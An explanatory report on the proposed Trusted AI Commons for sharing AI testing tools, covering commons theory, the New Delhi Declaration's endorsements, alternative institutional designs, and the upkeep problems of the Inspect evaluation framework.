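# A global AI safety commons: what would make shared testing and monitoring tools work

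## What would an AI safety commons hold, and in what sense is it a commons?

An AI safety commons is a set of tools, tests, methods and data for checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems, open to many users and run under agreed rules. The best-known attempt at one is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform that governments recognised in the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. The idea matters most to organisations that must make decisions about AI systems without their own laboratory.

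Suppose that a social affairs ministry, in a country with no such laboratory, wants to buy a chatbot that answers questions about child benefit. The vendor supplies high test scores, but all the tests were in English, and the people who will use the service speak two other languages. A wrong answer about eligibility could cost a family a year of payments. To check the product itself, the ministry would need software that sends questions to the chatbot and scores the replies. It would need questions in its own languages, written by people who know its benefit rules, and staff who can run the software and tell a real difference in scores from chance. It would need access to the model, preferably the version that citizens will use rather than a demonstration copy. It would also want to know what went wrong when other governments bought similar products. A foreign team could give away the software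 immediately, but it could not write the questions on local benefit rules, and only the vendor can grant access to the model.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The ministry runs one when it puts two hundred invented family situations to the chatbot and a caseworker marks the replies. If it fixes those two hundred situations and a scoring rule so that it can compare three vendors on equal terms, it has a *benchmark*. *Red-teaming* means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might pose as an applicant and try to get the chatbot to reveal another family's details. *Monitoring* means watching a system after release and collecting reports of incidents, such as a jump in complaints the week after the vendor updates the model. An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced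 AI systems and develops test methods, even if its official name differs, as with Britain's AI Security Institute.

A safety commons should include monitoring because a system that passes its tests can still go wrong in use. In a statement from Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western AI scientists argued that testing before release was not sufficient because advanced systems will interact with users and other AI systems in ways that are hard to predict. They suggested continuous automated checks and central databases of incidents. Gardels reproduces their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

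### Sorting what the commons would hold

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether a provider can keep people out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives an international example of each combination. An oil reserve that crosses a border is a private good, a satellite network is a club good, and a stable climate is a public good. Ocean fish, which anyone can catch but which can run out, are a common good, more often called a common-pool resource. The contents of a safety commons include all four kinds of good.

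| | Hard to keep others out | Easy to keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves as much for others** | Open test software (public good) | Members-only incident exchange (club good) |
| **Use leaves less for others** | Expert time promised to every member (common-pool resource) | Secret test set (private good) |

When the ministry downloads the software, everyone else can still use it, and once the code is public no one can withdraw it. Any number of people can also read a report in an incident exchange without using it up, but whoever runs the exchange can refuse access, and members may insist on that control before they admit to failures. The keepers of a secret test set decide who may use it, and each use exposes the items to one more system and perhaps to its developer, so the test gradually becomes less secret. These two features make the test set "private" in the sense used here,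 regardless of who owns it.

Expert time is harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues class specialised talent as both rivalrous and excludable, which is plainly right on the labour market, where engineers work for whoever pays. But a commons that promises help to every member cannot refuse any of them, so the time of its few engineers is rivalrous but not excludable, like the fish in a shared fishery. If a large agency fills the engineers' calendar in March, they have no time left for a ministry that needs help in April.

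Both properties come in degrees, and a resource can change cells. For example, once a secret test is published, its keepers can no longer control who uses it, and developers can train on it. A single set of rules for the whole commons would probably be a mistake, because open software is meant to be available to everyone, but unrestricted access would ruin a secret test set within weeks.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

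*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives a well-known warning about commons, using the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal receives nearly all of its value, which Hardin wrote as +1, but bears only a fraction of −1, because all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. As an invented example, if ten herdsmen share the damage equally and one more cow does twice as much damage as she earns, her owner gains 1 and loses 0.2. He is 0.8 ahead, while the group as a whole is 1 behind. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so the herd grows until the grass fails. Hardin's remedy for pasture was private property. For air and water, which are hard to fence, he wanted laws and taxes, or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

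Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later received the Nobel prize in economics, replied that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules, and that most shared resources do have them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarizes her argument. Ostrom distinguished open access, where anyone may take what they like, from resources that a bounded community governs under its own rules. She then documented such irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and alpine pastures, many of which had lasted for centuries. Hardin later narrowed his claim, writing in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin. That leaves a narrower disagreement than the textbook version, about whether users can manage a shared resource themselves.

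The main risk to much of a safety commons is neglect, rather than the overuse that ruins the herdsman's pasture. Test software doesn't wear out with use, but someone has to repair it. Suppose a repair takes one unit of work and is worth a tenth of a unit to each of fifty organisations. Together they would gain five units, but any one of them would have to put in a full unit to get back a tenth, so they all wait. Blomquist and colleagues expect this free-riding among countries, companies and research institutions, since each can benefit from the others' spending on safety.

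### The eight design principles

From the cases that had lasted, Ostrom drew eight design principles, which she published in 1990. In plain words:

1. Everyone knows what the shared resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules on taking suit local conditions and bear some relation to what users must put in.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Someone checks the state of the resource and the conduct of its users, and answers to those users.
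5. Rule-breakers face penalties that start small and rise with the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments accept the users' right to organise themselves.
8. In large systems, small groups sit inside bigger ones, and each level handles its own business.

Ostrom's principles have held up rather well for the kinds of local natural resources they were developed for. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) coded 91 later studies and 77 individual cases, mostly of forests, fisheries, irrigation and pasture. For each principle, it recorded whether the case satisfied it and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. Studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them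 slightly more than those that did (3.97 against 3.60 on a five-point scale), a difference well within chance, which suggests that the support didn't come from researchers finding what they were looking for. The statistical support was weakest for nesting, the eighth principle, which was significant only at the 10% level. This is a concern for an international commons, which would depend on nesting more than a village fishery does because it would have to join ministries, national institutes and a central secretariat.

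A larger difficulty is that all eight principles come from resources that people can use up, so several fit software poorly. A closed list of users protects a fishery, but it would remove the main advantage of open test code, which is that anyone can use it. Limits on when and how much a user may take, inspectors who count each user's catch, and penalties for catching too much have no purpose when use does not deplete the resource. For software, these principles apply only to upkeep: who contributes, who checks that the tests still work, and who decides to retire an outdated one. The principles about changing rules, settling disputes and organising do not depend on depletion.

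For the scarce items in the grid, though, Ostrom's list applies almost unchanged. A pool of experts needs booking limits. A secret test set needs a short list of users and a log of who ran what, and a user who is careless with the test items should lose access in stages.

### Applying the principles to AI

Garrido-Merchán addresses the software problem by treating maintenance as the scarce resource. He follows an argument that Ostrom and Charlotte Hess made about knowledge. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but the labour of documenting, hosting and correcting it is limited. Without maintenance, a benchmark becomes contaminated, meaning that its items leak into the training data of new models and make their scores misleading, and a software library becomes incompatible with the software around it. In his terms, a benchmark that its makers publish but never curate is open access, and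 neglect degrades it much as greed degrades Hardin's pasture.

His taxonomy crosses five layers of AI (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, energy) with Ostrom's eight principles, and grades how far existing institutions have developed in each of the forty cells. A safety commons would sit mainly in the knowledge and evaluation layer. He rates that layer as strong on voluntary contribution and on nesting, because open-source projects already work inside foundations, and foundations inside wider standards bodies. The layer is weak on penalties. A company that relies on a shared benchmark and gives nothing back risks little beyond the disapproval of its peers, and well-resourced companies gain most from such benchmarks. Across all five layers, graduated penalties are the least developed of the eight principles. He calls the result "a map, not a measurement", and the grades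 are one author's reading of the literature in a preprint.

He defines a commons-governed institution as one in which a defined community sets the terms of access, contribution and benefit. He calls the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that pools publicly funded computing power, a "quasi-commons" rather than a full commons, because administrators, not users, decide who is eligible and how much each user gets. By the same standard, a platform that a few governments fill with tools and everyone else downloads from would be closer to a public library. The ministry might find it very useful, but would have no say in which languages the next tests cover.

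He also argues that a commons that pools only one layer is fragile, and that durable ones combine several. This is plausible enough for testing, since a ministry can do little with testing software if it has no computing power to run it on and no access to the model. But the evidence for durability is thin, so the claim is best read as a hypothesis. One of the types he counts as enduring is a public AI initiative spanning all five layers, and he cites as examples a 2024 white paper and an article on decentralised autonomous organisations.

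### Safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues compare protection from AI accidents to a stable climate, because its benefits cross borders and one country's share does not reduce another's. But many of the means of producing that protection are scarce or closed. The paper distinguishes three layers. The technical layer contains safe and reliable systems, along with open evaluation tools and testing frameworks, which people have to build and maintain. The knowledge layer is scientific understanding, which gains from wider participation, although expertise remains concentrated in a few institutions and regions. The institutional layer consists of governance frameworks and incident response procedures, which others can copy freely, but the trained staff needed to make them work are in short supply. All three layers depend on skilled people, so a ministry could download the tools,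 read the research and adopt the incident procedure in a week and still lack the staff to use them.

The paper also distinguishes global goods by how they are produced, which suggests that different parts of a commons need different kinds of effort. Some goods, such as a better test method, depend on a single breakthrough, which one strong laboratory can produce for everyone. Others, such as a collection of test questions in a hundred languages, depend on the sum of many contributions. Still others depend on the weakest participant. Incident monitoring is partly like this, because a failure that goes unrecorded in one country can recur in another.

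Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that calling AI safety a public good can do harm. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may find it easier to escape theirs. Governments may also keep safety tools to themselves to gain an advantage over rivals. And safety work can't always be separated from work that makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols as separable, but not evaluation frameworks that require sophisticated AI reasoning. This distinction hardly matters for testing a benefits chatbot, but the "open test software" in the grid may also help make AI more capable when it is built to test the most advanced models.

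The ministry cannot tell from this theory whether a given commons is worth its time. Even if governments sign a declaration and a secretariat puts a catalogue of tools online, the ministry may still buy the chatbot based on the vendor's English scores. It needs a way to distinguish a commons that changes how people test AI from one that only shows that governments care.

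## What has been proposed, and what did governments agree to in New Delhi?

The Trusted AI Commons came out of the preparations for the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth global AI summit, after Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and the first in a developing country. India organised the work around seven themes, and the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" took up the idea of a commons. The idea was still at an early stage when the group met at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras on 11 December 2025. The first topic in the meeting's programme, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), from the institute's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), was the "need and interest" in a repository for AI safety, with a focus on the Global South. The repository "would possibly comprise" datasets and benchmarks, tools, best practices and governance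 protocols. Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds benchmarks, was due to give a keynote called "AI Safety Commons". About twenty people were then to discuss the subject in private.

Ten weeks later governments recognised a commons with "Trusted" in its name instead of "Safety". The New Delhi Declaration doesn't contain the words "safe" or "safety", and refers instead to AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust". CPPR's *India AI Summit*, by Varsha Radhakrishnan of the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi, describes the summit's emphasis on impact as an intentional shift away from a focus on risk. The new name fits that shift, but the planned contents changed much less and are still mostly things a tester would want.

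### What the framework provides for

The founding document is the Framework for the Trusted AI Commons. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of what the summit produced, includes it by title. CPPR gives the most detailed account of the framework's contents and quotes from it.

The framework starts from the premise that governments broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI but have "limited mechanisms for implementation" and uneven access to resources, technical support and institutional capacity. The social affairs ministry with the benefits chatbot fits this description. Its officials already agree that a chatbot should be accurate and fair, but they need a way to find out whether this one is.

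The proposal is for an open, federated repository, in which the material usually stays with the organisations that made it and a shared catalogue points to it. CPPR lists five kinds of content: evaluation tools, benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. Everyone may use them, but the designers were thinking particularly of countries with few resources. Federation keeps the central body small, since nobody has to hand over their software or pay for one large archive. It also makes each organisation responsible for repairing its own tools. If a university team stops maintaining its test, the catalogue can go on listing it long after it has stopped working, a form of neglect that Garrido-Merchán warned about.

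Nearly everything on CPPR's list is a public good, so the repository doesn't need to schedule access or vet users. But the list contains no secret test sets, incident reports, computing power or access to companies' models. The Commons would give the ministry only the software it was missing, and perhaps some test questions if a contributor had written them in the right languages.

The design is also modular, so each country can choose the parts it wants and fit them into its own rules. A country with a detailed AI law and a country with none could use the same fairness test and set different pass marks. This avoids a long argument about whose law is best, but local changes to the tests make results harder to compare. If one government translates a benchmark and drops the questions that make no sense locally, and another rewrites half of them, their scores no longer measure quite the same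 thing.

The commons is supposed to rely on a "light-touch" secretariat hosted by India, an informal steering group that meets twice a year, and voluntary networks of contributors who supply the material. The steering group can set priorities, but it probably meets too rarely to decide which submitted tools to include or to notice when one breaks. Someone at the secretariat or in the contributor networks would have to do that, but CPPR doesn't specify who in its account.

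The framework doesn't require compliance or create liability. According to CPPR, a government that endorses it doesn't have to contribute a tool, test its own systems, publish what it finds, or turn down products that are untested or fail testing.

### Two kinds of support

Far more governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration than endorsed the framework, and the two endorsements mean different things.

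The Declaration, in the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), mentions the Commons in one sentence. In it, governments "recognize the development of the voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons", which they describe as a collaborative platform that brings together technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices for all to use and adapt. They also recognise its voluntary guidance note. Strictly, they recognise only that someone is developing the platform, and they do not promise to join it, pay for it or use it.

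"Recognize" is slightly more favorable than "take note", the phrase governments used for most of the summit's other initiatives, but the difference matters little. In United Nations usage, taking note of something expresses neither approval nor disapproval. In the same text, governments also "recognize" that better research infrastructure can help science, and that does not commit them to build any.

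The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that went to EU delegations on 10 February, already contains the sentence word for word, so negotiators did not weaken it at the last minute. An earlier draft may have been stronger. The weak wording helps to explain the long list of endorsers, which includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. These governments were unlikely to all accept a text that required much of them.

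Published counts of those endorsers range from 88 to 92 because governments kept adding their names after the summit and writers treated international organisations differently. On 21 February India's IT minister announced 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the same total and names the organisations as the EU and IFAD, the United Nations fund for agricultural development. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) listed 89 countries and the EU but did not mention IFAD. Adding IFAD makes 91, the figure in both CPPR's account and Chandrasekhar and Ávila's *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (2026). The foreign ministry's list has 90 countries, the EU and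 IFAD, 92 in all. The number of countries therefore seems to have risen from 86 to 89 to 90. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Week, so more than two dozen attended without endorsing the text.

The framework has far fewer supporters. CPPR reports that by February 2026 it was backed by 22 countries, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. The United States was not among them. The figure of 22 comes from this one account, so it deserves some caution. One of the named supporters, Nigeria, does not appear among the Declaration's 92 endorsers.

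The United States endorsed the Declaration but stayed out of the framework. To explain this, CPPR points to Michael Kratsios, a White House official who has rejected the idea that AI governance should be global. The Declaration's sentence recognising a voluntary platform is compatible with that view. The framework's secretariat and steering group, however informal, look more like an institution, which is probably why the United States stayed out, although no American explanation has been found.

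The 22 governments are the better starting point for judging the Commons, because they endorsed the document that sets out how it would work. But the number of endorsers doesn't indicate how many have contributed a tool or used one.

### The other commons at the same summit

The Declaration also mentions a Global AI Impact Commons, and people often confuse the two. The Impact Commons collects examples of AI in use so that others can copy them. Governments "take note" of it as a voluntary initiative to help successful uses of AI spread between regions. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, the head of India's AI mission, described the "global AI commons" as "a repository of use cases for AI in key sectors" (The Decoder, *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a "Global AI Commons"*). He gave priority to education, health and agriculture.

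The ministry might find a description of a benefits chatbot that another country already runs in the Impact Commons, with advice on how to set one up. The Trusted AI Commons would hold a test for whether such a chatbot gives wrong answers. Governments and companies generally submit their use cases because they think they went well, but a testing tool is only useful if it can show that something went badly.

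*What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) treats the use-case platform and the Trusted AI Commons as one project, following Singh's remark about use cases directly with the Declaration's sentence on the Commons. The mistake is easy to make because "AI commons" has also been used more broadly. Jibu Elias, a researcher who has worked with the Indian government, told the Financial Times that the phrase was a way to argue that AI capabilities, datasets and safety norms should not become the private infrastructure of a few companies. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) gave the use-case platform a separate chapter in their review of the summit for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. News that "the AI commons" has gained fifty entries may therefore be about use cases rather than testing tools.

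### The record since the summit

The most concrete step towards filling the Commons came on 17 February, two days before leaders met. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that works extensively on AI policy, opened a call for open-source tools that assess, measure or monitor the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI. Its partners in the call were the India AI Impact Summit, the UK AI Security Institute, the French AI company Mistral, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and ROOST, a non-profit that develops open-source safety tools. The deadline was 31 March 2026.

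The organisers compared the present with the early days of personal computing, when free antivirus software let people without technical training protect their machines. They wanted AI testing to become ordinary in the same way, since many existing tools are proprietary or need an expert to run them. The comparison is limited because an antivirus program can do the same job in Lagos as in London, while a test of whether a chatbot answers questions about benefit rules correctly has to change with the rules and the language.

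In return for their work, contributors would have selected tools listed in the OECD's existing catalogue and promoted by the partners, and would help shape the "upcoming" Trusted AI Commons. The organisers offered no money and no help with maintaining the tools. Tools would enter the catalogue first and then "inform" the Commons, but the organisers did not specify how.

Three days later the call gained ministerial backing. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired a council meeting in New Delhi of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD. Their summary, OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), lists the call and a contribution to the Trusted AI Commons among the group's key projects. This backing matters more than another endorsement would because the partnership has a working secretariat at the OECD that could collect and publish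 tools.

Eight web searches and three news searches found no full text of the framework, launch announcement, report of a steering-group meeting or results from the call for tools. None looked specifically for a budget or for organisations using the Commons, so those two questions remain open. The Commons may still have launched, since a small secretariat can work for months without a press release. But a repository depends heavily on publicity, because people cannot use a tool they have never heard of. If the steering group began its half-yearly meetings after the summit, the first should have taken place by about August 2026.

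The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* was still gaining entries in November 2026, including a Swiss fairness test for AI tutors and a data-protection checklist for companies in Qatar. Its main page does not mention the Trusted AI Commons. The catalogue predates the call and accepts submissions from anyone without vetting them, so its growth does not measure the Commons' progress.

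India's AI Safety Institute, the Indian institution best placed to support the secretariat, was also unfinished. Ayush (2026), in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, reported on 7 October that the national AI mission had 13 projects on safe and trusted AI and planned to add more after the institute was formally set up. The report does not link these projects to the Commons. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, complained that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date".

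That complaint may be too sweeping, depending on what counts as a safety benchmark. The OECD catalogue lists an Indian safety dataset, RAIL-HH-10K, with 10,000 pairs of harmful and safe responses scored on eight ethical dimensions. It is not a clear counterexample, because most of it is for training models rather than testing them, and its makers built it from data released by Anthropic, an American company. If Vatsa is roughly right, the host of the Commons would at first mainly distribute other countries' tests, which are the least likely to cover Indian languages and public services.

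### Four other designs

The New Delhi plan asks very little of its members. Other proposals pool different things, and several would ask for more.

| Design | What members pool | Who runs it | What binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted AI Commons** | Tools, benchmarks and methods | A secretariat in India, with an informal steering group | A voluntary endorsement |
| **Evaluation consortium (2023)** | The evaluation work of AI developers and outside testers | The consortium | Terms of membership, still to be settled |
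| **Public red-teaming exercise (2025)** | Testers' time and the failures they find | The organisers of each exercise | The rules of that exercise |
| **Network of national institutes** | Information, methods and joint research | Each institute, with light coordination | A shared mission statement |
| **Joint laboratory** | Money, staff and computers | A council of member states | Usually a treaty, with dues |

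Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed the consortium in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023). They thought that testing the most advanced systems for harms to whole societies suffered from too few kinds of evaluator, misdirected effort and bad incentives. For instance, a testing firm that depends on an AI company for access and income has a reason not to embarrass it. The consortium would include both developers and outside evaluators, and would help manage companies' responsible scaling policies, which set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more dangerous.

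Including developers in the proposed body would address the largest gap in the Trusted AI Commons, because only they can open their models to testers. It would also give them a say in how they are examined. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the voting rules and funding sources, which were still unsettled. The proposal's next steps began with asking for feedback and ended with raising funds and founding the body.

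The cooperative public red-teaming exercise, proposed in 2025 and tried out in pilots, pools testers from outside the AI companies. Organisers give them access to one or more models for a limited time and ask them to provoke particular kinds of failure. Reviewers check the attempts, and the confirmed failures go into a shared record. Singapore ran a similar event in late 2024, in which participants from several Asian countries looked for cultural bias in English and their own languages.

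This partly suits the ministry's problem, because a caseworker who has spent ten years explaining child benefit to parents knows which misunderstandings are common and can try them on a chatbot without being able to program. But the exercise is temporary, and its results describe only the models that people tested that week. Unless the organisers turn the results into a test that others can repeat, people can learn little from them about the version the vendor releases in the autumn. Volunteers also check only what occurs to them, so the number of failures they find is a poor estimate of how often a system fails in ordinary use.

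A federated network of national institutes already exists. In May 2024 the UK government announced that ten countries and the EU had agreed to work towards one. Members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, track incidents, and pool resources for research. The network started work that November in San Francisco. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the founding members as institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

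Each member pays for and directs its own staff, so the network needs hardly any central budget. Members can also do technical work that a catalogue doesn't allow, such as running the same test in two countries and finding out why the results differ. But to take part, a government needs an institute, or at least an office that does the work of one. Kenya was the only African founder, no founder came from Latin America, and India was absent. The United States was a founding member, although it did not endorse the framework in New Delhi. Roughly speaking, the Trusted AI Commons is for countries that can't test AI systems, unlike the network, which connected countries that already could.

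The most far-reaching option is a single joint laboratory, funded by governments and with its own staff and computers, like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It could keep its tests secret, hire people with the skills to write them, and repair its software without waiting for volunteers. But member states would first have to agree on a site, a budget and how to divide votes, which could take years. The laboratory would probably concentrate on the most powerful models from the largest companies, so a ministry with a question about a small vendor's chatbot might wait a long time.

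These designs could work together. For example, a laboratory or a network might develop a test, the Trusted AI Commons might distribute it, and a public exercise might supply examples in local languages. But only the New Delhi design lets a government with no testers, laboratory or budget take part from the first day.

### The criticisms and the opt-in reply

The most common criticism of the New Delhi design is that it isn't binding. CPPR cites Amnesty International's complaint that AI summits produce "techno-solutionist narratives and soft governance instruments", and warns that a repository with no binding agreement to audit systems in use may fail to earn public trust. The design is indeed voluntary, but a binding rule may not need to be international. A government could require its own ministries to run a test from the Commons before they buy a chatbot, and that rule would be binding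 in that country even if the Commons remained voluntary. The Commons could therefore still work without a treaty, but someone would have to write the national rules, and endorsing the framework doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

CPPR calls the United States' distance from the effort a structural constraint, because Washington rejects global governance while promoting exports of American AI. American software will reach users even without White House support, and the OECD catalogue already lists several American testing toolkits. The Commons loses more without the US government's help. American officials could share what they have learned from testing advanced models, and they could press American companies to open those models to foreign testers, which no repository can do by itself. The companies did make voluntary commitments in New Delhi, but separately from the framework.

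Critics also object to who was given a platform. CPPR notes that heads of state and technology executives had a leaders' plenary and a chief executives' roundtable, while civil society groups, labour leaders and human rights defenders had no platform of equal standing. This could affect the tests themselves, since whoever writes a benchmark decides what counts as a failure. A vendor might count a chatbot's polite refusal to answer as a safe response, but it is a failure for a parent who then gives up and never claims the money. An organisation that advises claimants would probably notice this. Some non-profits were involved, as Mozilla and ROOST helped to run the call for tools, but the call was addressed to "AI practitioners, researchers, and builders", and few advice charities would describe themselves that way.

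Chandrasekhar and Ávila argue that the Declaration contains no concrete commitments to open source and is symbolic at best. They warn of "openwashing", which means advertising something as open while keeping control of the parts that matter. The Declaration's text supports their point about commitments. It refers to open-source applications only "where appropriate", and it describes the Commons as something that all can access and adapt but does not specify a licence. The licence matters because a ministry that may download a benchmark but not alter it cannot legally publish a translation. The OECD call partly answers the objection, since it was specifically for open-source tools. But that condition applied to one call with a March deadline, and the Declaration doesn't extend it to whatever the Commons takes in later.

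Basu raises a different doubt, about India's motives, and sees a pattern of "repository diplomacy". India launched a global repository of digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as those for identity and payments) during its G20 presidency, and it has promoted a portal for cooperation on cybersecurity at the United Nations. Such projects let India lead the Global South without taking sides between Washington, Beijing and Brussels, but he judges their results so far to be relatively modest. That track record is more worrying than a mixed motive, which need not spoil a useful tool. It suggests that the host may get most of the diplomatic credit from launching a repository and then have little reason to pay for the dull work afterwards.

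The reply to these criticisms is that an opt-in design lets poorer countries begin now. CPPR points out that the summit's approach let nearly a hundred countries take part without first agreeing on a binding text. It adds that for Nigeria or Tanzania, shared benchmarks for checking the fairness of a system the government wants to buy would be "a real capacity gain". Basu, despite his doubts, accepts that repositories can be useful to developing countries and come without conditions. The argument is strong because ministries are buying AI systems this year, and a treaty that arrived in 2032 would be too late to help them.

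But it works only if there is something to opt into, and the searches found no sign that the Commons had opened. The Commons also has to offer more than what is already free. The ministry can download testing software from the OECD's catalogue today, without its government endorsing anything. But the catalogue doesn't provide anyone to tell the ministry which tools work in its two languages, or to sit with its staff while they run the first test. The framework itself lists technical support and institutional capacity among the things countries lack, and according to CPPR, the only people in the design who might provide them are volunteers.

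## Which shared testing tools exist, and how well do they work?

Anyone can already download good software for testing AI systems. The most widely used shared tool for language models is probably Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect*, an index entry for the project, lists its licence as MIT, which lets anyone copy and alter the code for free. The social affairs ministry could install it today, but how much it learned about its benefits chatbot would depend on the parts that users have to supply themselves.

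### How a test works in Inspect

An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The UK AI Security Institute's introductory guide, *Inspect*, illustrates these parts with the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. The dataset is a table of questions and their right answers. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model is asked where Hannah will look for it. The right answer is "pantry", since she moved it herself.

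The solver puts each question to the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply. The guide's example chains three steps, in which the model reasons step by step, answers, and then criticises its own answer. The scorer compares the reply with the right answer. Matching words is enough if the reply is just "pantry", but models often reply at length, so in the example a second model marks the reply. Inspect then saves a log of the run, where testers can read individual questions and replies in a browser.

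The ministry's dataset would be its two hundred invented family situations, each with a caseworker's answer. To compare models from several companies, staff change only the model's name in the command. If a vendor's chatbot has an unusual interface, a programmer first has to write a connector for it. A caseworker who can't program can still read the failed replies in the log and decide whether the chatbot or the marking was wrong.

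So a second user can reuse the machinery but has to write the questions, answers and marking guidance. Simple tests need little hardware. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), most of the ready-made tests run with half a gigabyte of free memory, although a few that simulate whole computers need up to 32 gigabytes.

Testing the most advanced models takes far more than Inspect alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* lists what else a serious testing team needs: somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to companies' models, and computers to host models on. Most teams build this from scratch and rarely document it. The institute has published its own methods, with code where it can, so that other organisations can copy the design. They would still have to pay for the computers and hire people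 to run them.

### Who uses Inspect, and who repairs it

More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, dropped its own software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR, another testing organisation, built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's list of Inspect extensions includes tools made by Anthropic and by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is real uptake, because these groups had alternatives and some were already using them. But they are all specialists, and none of the named users is an organisation like the ministry, which has no testers of its own.

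Inspect's companion project, Inspect Evals, is a collection of ready-made tests, mostly public benchmarks that volunteers have rewritten to run in Inspect. It had more than 70 tests in mid-2025. By May 2026 it had over 120, made up of more than 200 tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*.

The collection grew faster than the funding to maintain it. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, maintained it under contract to the UK institute. According to *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact's funding appeal from autumn 2025, the organisation had asked for enough money to increase its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time posts to 3. It got £53,000 for three months, which paid for 1.2 posts. It estimated that this left it with about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer bug reports and review contributions promptly. Private grant-makers supplied $50,000 to fill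 the gap, and one of them wrote that the project deserved hundreds of thousands or millions from a larger funder.

Staff at the British and American government institutes were using these tests, in some cases to check models before release, but told Arcadia that they didn't trust all of them. They ran their own checks first, duplicating work that a shared collection is supposed to save. Some tests crashed. Others failed silently, for instance when a badly configured tool gave a model a low score on a task it never had a fair chance to do. Tests also depend on other people's software. A new version of one widely used library broke some evaluations, and Arcadia warned that such changes can also alter a test's behavior without anyone noticing. Arcadia was appealing for funds, so it had reason to stress such problems, but the problems are specific and the complaints came from users.

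In May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting new test code. Contributors now keep a test in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. The maintainers had concluded that checking every submission thoroughly took too long, and that one big package was too hard to keep stable because a change to one test could break another. The New Delhi framework proposes the same federated structure for the Trusted AI Commons, and upkeep is a weakness of both. By the project's own account, its checks on outside tests are "fairly minimal".

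According to Inspect Evals' guide to the register, an AI coding assistant still checks whether a submitted test runs, is accurately described and is secure. A bad result can block the listing, although a maintainer may waive the block. The stricter code standards that the maintainers once enforced are now only a "self-review tool", according to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*. Generality Labs, the nonprofit that is the current maintainer, accepts code changes to the older tests only from people it has approved in advance. Everyone else can report a fault and send in the log. Ostrom would probably have recognised this as a community drawing a boundary around its scarce resource, the maintainers' time.

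### Can someone else get the same score?

A shared test is much less useful if two people who run it on the same model get different results. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Inspect Evals tried to prevent this. Contributors ran each rewritten test on an advanced model, compared the result with the originally published one, and had to investigate any gap of more than 5%. Such gaps were fairly common, often because the original publication didn't give the exact settings. Running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so contributors often checked only a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the items, which can miss rare errors. The paper also points out that when many people rely on one collection, a mistake in it affects all of them.

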